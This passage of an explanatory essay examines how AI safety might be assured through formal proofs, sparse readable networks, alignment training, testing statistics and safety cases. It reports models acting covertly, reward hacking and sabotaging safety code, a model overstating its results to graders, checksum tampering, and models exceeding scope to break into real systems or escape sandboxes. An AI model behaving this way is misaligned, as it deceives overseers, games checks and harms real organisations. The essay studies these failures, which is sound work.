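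Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee will be weaker where the model is less reliable. They also say that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

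The reply about dangerous AI is insufficient because the verifier needs a world model that people can trust, and a capable AI's accurate model may be as hard to read as the rest of its network. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model could instead list a range of things people might do, and the AI would have to be safe whichever of them happens.

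The seL4 proof treats other programs in a similar way, and it works because the kernel can stop a program from accessing memory that doesn't belong to it. A chatbot has no such control over its users. If the model of users' behaviour includes anything they could do with an answer, even a recipe might lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject nearly everything. If it includes only sensible behaviour, the guarantee no longer covers the people developers worry about most.

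The point that every approach relies on assumptions is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing model.

 

Recent research has made some progress on learning such models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI agent build a simplified symbolic model alongside its learned one. A verifier would reason about the symbolic model, and researchers would measure how far the two diverge. This is still mostly a plan. Yu (2026) warns in a review of the field, *Towards Safe World Models*, that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in what the system observes or remembers can also lead to unsafe decisions.

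### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, through a programme that Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

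Dalrymple has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of these skills anyway. The £18 million for the cancelled part went into software tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

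ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Earlier projects will run to their scheduled end. In one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. The programme ends in late 2027.

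Cybersecurity suits formal proof unusually well. ARIA points out that a purely digital attacker can only send bits to code running on hardware, so defenders can in principle describe every possible route of attack. Ammann also cites a precedent, an American military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

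ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better defences. It doesn't say that modelling the open world proved too hard, but most of the new money goes to problems more like seL4 than like the harmful chatbot. The programme may make the software around AI much safer without testing whether anyone can prove that an AI's advice is harmless.

### What cheap proofs change

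Computer-checked proofs take far less time and human effort than they did in 2009. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years, but dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The agents wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, about 65 times the length of the seL4 proof.

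The agents did not succeed at first. They lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They did much better on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped to build. The platform maps which statements depend on which, so many agents can work on different parts at once. Anthropic's researchers also tried it with just three personal Claude subscriptions. In three days the agents produced a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

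Nobody has to trust these agents, because Lean checks every step they write. Dalrymple thinks such a checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. Claude's tampering with the checksum in *Snowboard Kids 2* suggests that people should still prevent the agents from altering the checker.

However, Lean can't check whether the agents have proved the right statement. This was easy to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and is almost four centuries old. A program confirmed that the agents' version matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. But a safety specification for a chatbot has no agreed version to compare it with.

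The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months to write, while the proof took 20 person-years. Making proofs much easier would therefore remove nearly all of the work of building another seL4, but it wouldn't solve the problem of specifying harm, which nobody has managed to do even when no proof was required.

Making proofs easier to produce does help a little with specifications. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the design. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help further, for instance by finding where two proposed specifications disagree. People would still have to choose between them. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme studies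 how people can write and check these.

A trained neural network may have no manageable proof that it behaves well, whereas mathematicians already knew how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Ammann suggests looking for certificates, which are hard to find but comparatively easy to check. One kind is a quantity that falls at every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. If the system would need more of this quantity than it has to reach a dangerous state, it must stay safe. An AI can search for such a quantity, and a simple program can check it. This could work for a network that balances a power grid, because engineers can specify which states are dangerous.

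### Networks trained to be readable

A different approach is to change the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

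The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, the researchers used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit, holding the removed parts at their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

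The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 40 symbols they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This successful prediction is a much better sign of understanding than a successful repair, because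 the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

The researchers chose these examples partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day to work out. More complicated behaviour still involved neurons with several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret many of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

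A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce this, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They had also not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable. But larger sparse models combined ability and readability better, so the researchers hope to reach the level of GPT-3.

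They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, by training a sparse model along with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. If this works on larger models, sparse networks may be more useful for reverse engineering ordinary networks than for replacing them.

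Designers can also give parts of a network their meanings in advance. In a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds, the network first estimates features that people have named, such as wing colour, and then chooses the species from those estimates alone. This is much harder to do in a language model, because nobody can list every concept that a text might require, and none of the leading language models works this way. If designers add unnamed units to fill the gaps, those units are as opaque as the ones in an ordinary network. Wentworth's point about symbols also applies, since a unit labelled "wing colour" may have learned to respond to something else.

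### Where the principles come from

The seL4 team built a clear kernel without first reverse engineering an opaque one, but they could learn from a long line of earlier microkernels, which people had also designed. Wentworth replied to Krueger that AI researchers have no such stock of principles, and sparse training doesn't provide one in advance. Gradient descent still finds the mechanism, and researchers then have to work out what it found, although sparsity makes this far easier.

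To get around this for some tasks, Dalrymple and colleagues mention replacing a neural network with ordinary software that people can verify. Researchers might extract the software from a trained network, which would require a good deal of reverse engineering, or an AI could write it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If an AI also supplies a proof, people can rely on the program without understanding the AI that wrote it.

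This supports Krueger's side for any task that people can specify and an ordinary program can do. Much of the software around AI systems, including the software meant to contain them, performs such tasks. Open-ended conversation is not such a task, and the only networks people know how to build well for it are still opaque.

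## What training for aligned behaviour achieves without understanding

Developers can train a neural network to hold useful conversations without understanding how it works, and all the leading chatbots depend on this kind of training. Developers have much more trouble showing that the training has worked.

### From a written standard to a trained model

Training for aligned behaviour starts with a model that has learned to predict text and a document that sets out how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes one of its rules, that Claude should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Anthropic can state this rule in a sentence but can't check it directly, because it would have to observe Claude to do so.

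Next, the developer collects examples of good answers, written by people or other models, and fine-tunes the model on them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of data. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now the words come from the example answers.

Examples can't cover everything, so raters also compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the same curve as in the XOR networks. With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%.

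In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common version maximises the average of this quantity:

- r(x, y) − β·ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is a request and y is the model's answer. The model now gives that answer with probability π(y|x), compared with π₀(y|x) before this stage. The second term penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, and β sets the size of the penalty. For programming tasks, automatic tests of the code often replace the reward model. Finally, the developer tests the model's behaviour and returns to an earlier stage if the results are poor.

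The developer chooses the rules, the examples, the instructions to raters and the tests, but not the mechanism that produces the model's behaviour, because both formulas depend only on what the model writes and how likely it was to write it. A model that reports its mistakes because it represents honesty as a goal gets the same score as one that reports them because raters usually reward doing so. The two may behave differently when a lie would please the rater more.

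### How much misbehaviour training removes

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they wrote a short specification against covert action and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the specification before acting. Across 26 tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

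This is roughly a thirtyfold improvement on unfamiliar tasks, and the researchers didn't need to know what inside the models had caused the covert actions. But 0.4% is still a lot for a model in constant use. If a model faced 100 such situations, each with an independent 0.4% risk, the chance of at least one covert action would be 33%. The tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

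Results for newer models are mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often of the models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

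A measured rate of misbehaviour can also be low partly because graders miss some of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Claude Fable 5.2 a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first even the 10% looked like grading errors, because Fable 5.2 described its solutions so convincingly, but the numbers in its descriptions didn't match those in its code. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a separate programming task with known flaws. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that it lies and overstates its results about as often as Opus 5.5.

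### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also produce behaviour that nobody asked for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes. The effect apparently depended on what the flawed code implied about whoever would write it, since the code in the educational version could be just as insecure.

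The effect was smaller than the best-known figure suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% were misaligned on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

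Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. This is more surprising, because a reward is a single number, with no malicious text for the model to copy. Wang and colleagues think the model already represents many kinds of character from the text it first learned to predict. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making bad advice more likely, but it also makes other things such a character would say more likely.

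Wang and colleagues found good evidence for this inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The feature became noticeably more active even when only 5% of the training answers were bad and behavioural tests found no misalignment. A developer could use such a feature as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues found it when they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

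It isn't clear how many models are susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to be more affected (correlation 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight open-weight models and thirteen sets of training data. It also warns that a single misalignment rate can hide which behaviours changed, and that some wrong answers may reflect lost knowledge rather than bad intentions. So a developer can't reliably tell in advance whether a particular model is at risk.

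Several remedies work without much understanding of the mechanism. In the table, the results for the added secure code come from Wang and colleagues. Schreiber and Goldstein either obtained or cite the others.

| Remedy | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fine-tuning earlier | In 5 of 7 cases, no significant misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned | Did not work this well when the task was to give reckless medical advice |
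| Use a lower learning rate | 76.5% less misalignment in GPT-4o, with 97.7% of task performance kept | Some misalignment remained |
| Fine-tune again on 120 examples of secure code | Misalignment fell to 0.1% | Some other misbehaviours did not return fully to their original levels |
| Ask for the bad behaviour in the prompt during fine-tuning | Misalignment fell from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini | Targeted prompts can bring much of it back |

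Some apparent cures for misalignment may have other explanations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign its models almost at once, largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work in which three remedies used in practice made misalignment rarer, but particular triggers, including some harmless prompts, still produced it. A behavioural test that omitted those triggers would make such a remedy look like a complete cure.

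### When cheating earns the reward

Developers don't normally train models on insecure code, but they do sometimes reward cheating by accident. If automatic tests decide the reward for a programming task, a model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had let a model learn to do this in programming tasks from the company's own training process, and that other misconduct increased as the model learned to cheat. When researchers asked the model to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

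Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a correct solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing code that returned the expected answers, and the prompt hinted at these tricks. After training, they gave the model opportunities to misbehave in other ways. In one scenario, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Such misconduct rose clearly only in runs in which the model learned to cheat.

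The most effective remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way still cheated on the programming tasks, but scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had found the same, although another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit in the models they tried. Developers can also fix the programming tests so that cheating isn't rewarded, provided they find all the loopholes.

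The models learned to pass the tests by cheating both with and without the inoculation prompt, so their rewards did not show which ones would misbehave elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before training by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. By every behavioural measure, this changed the model's views. It approved of reward hacking when asked, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. But this extensive questioning gave a misleading picture of how the model would respond to further training. After learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating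 and bad character instead of replacing it.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of the time, and a developer runs n independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

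After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million uses.

The tests must also be independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and made 100 small variations of each, and the model always handles a scenario's variations the same way, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the limit is about 3%.

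More importantly, the limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A model might always misbehave on one kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 of the inputs the developer samples from. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests would include no such request. In that case the model would pass every test, but anyone who discovered that kind of request could trigger the misbehaviour every time.

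Recent incidents show how much the failure rate depends on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training and found no other cases as serious. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly have contained none. But Anthropic had found three of the four in a set of about 141,000 transcripts from security exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one in 47,000.

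The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a far higher rate in one exercise. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and the two investigations may not have counted the same things. But they differ so much that an overall failure rate is a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular job.

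Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that overseeing models by reading their reasoning is getting harder.

### How developers argue that a model is safe

Tests alone can't rule out rare failures, so developers also use measures that limit the damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to a given context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes three contexts: research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one context to the next.

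EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the requirements. During research, OpenAI keeps its models off the live internet and has teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments. Before a model can be used more widely by employees, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring would detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, examines alerts from internal use and has outsiders test its most capable models. It has held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

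Many of these safeguards would be useful even if training had failed. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face, which showed that isolated environments were not enough to contain them. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, but monitors, a second safeguard, detected it, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training.

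Several safeguards are much better than one if they fail independently. For example, if a model misbehaves in 0.4% of cases and a monitor misses 5% of those, misbehaviour goes unnoticed in only 0.02% of cases. But if the model misbehaves mainly when it can disguise what it is doing, the monitor will miss far more than 5%. To tell whether the failures are independent, developers would need to know something about why the model misbehaves.

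Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models. It judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

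Combining the four reasons is legitimate, but it adds less if one error could undermine them all. If each had a 30% chance of being mistaken, independently of the others, the chance that all four were mistaken would be 0.8%. If they all relied on one doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 30%. They might all assume, for example, that a new model resembles earlier ones, and the report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations. It also acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

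The argument's conclusion does change with evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", because incidents in security exercises had made the company less certain. However, these ratings are expert judgements, and they don't set an upper limit on the probability of harm as a series of independent tests without failures does.

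Some current and former employees of AI companies are less confident. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, told colleagues and the public that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. They worry that reinforcement learning makes models better at exploiting the reward, including by getting around safeguards.

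OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models they describe. But the sources have seen models that the public tests don't cover, and their account fits what both companies have published about their own incidents.

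### Good behaviour and the evidence for it

Training is clearly the easier way to get good behaviour from a language model. A short specification and some further training removed most covert actions from o3. Nobody can yet write by hand the weights of a model that holds a conversation, let alone an honest one. Developers can also correct many faults without finding their cause, often with surprisingly little data.

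The same flexibility makes assurance harder. If 120 good examples can remove most misalignment and 6,000 bad ones can introduce it, evidence about a model may not hold after its next round of training. Developers have to repeat their tests for each new version, and the number of tests they need rises in proportion to the reliability they want to demonstrate.

Proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took far longer than building it, but the proof covers every request a program could make to the kernel, and the team could see which parts they still had to prove. Ten million more tests of a language model would not establish what it does in situations unlike the tests.

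For many uses, a failure rate estimated from tests is often enough, provided a person checks the model's work and can undo its mistakes. It is not enough for an agent that can do irreversible damage before anyone notices, because the developer would have to rule out failures that are too rare to appear in tests or that occur only in situations nobody has tried.
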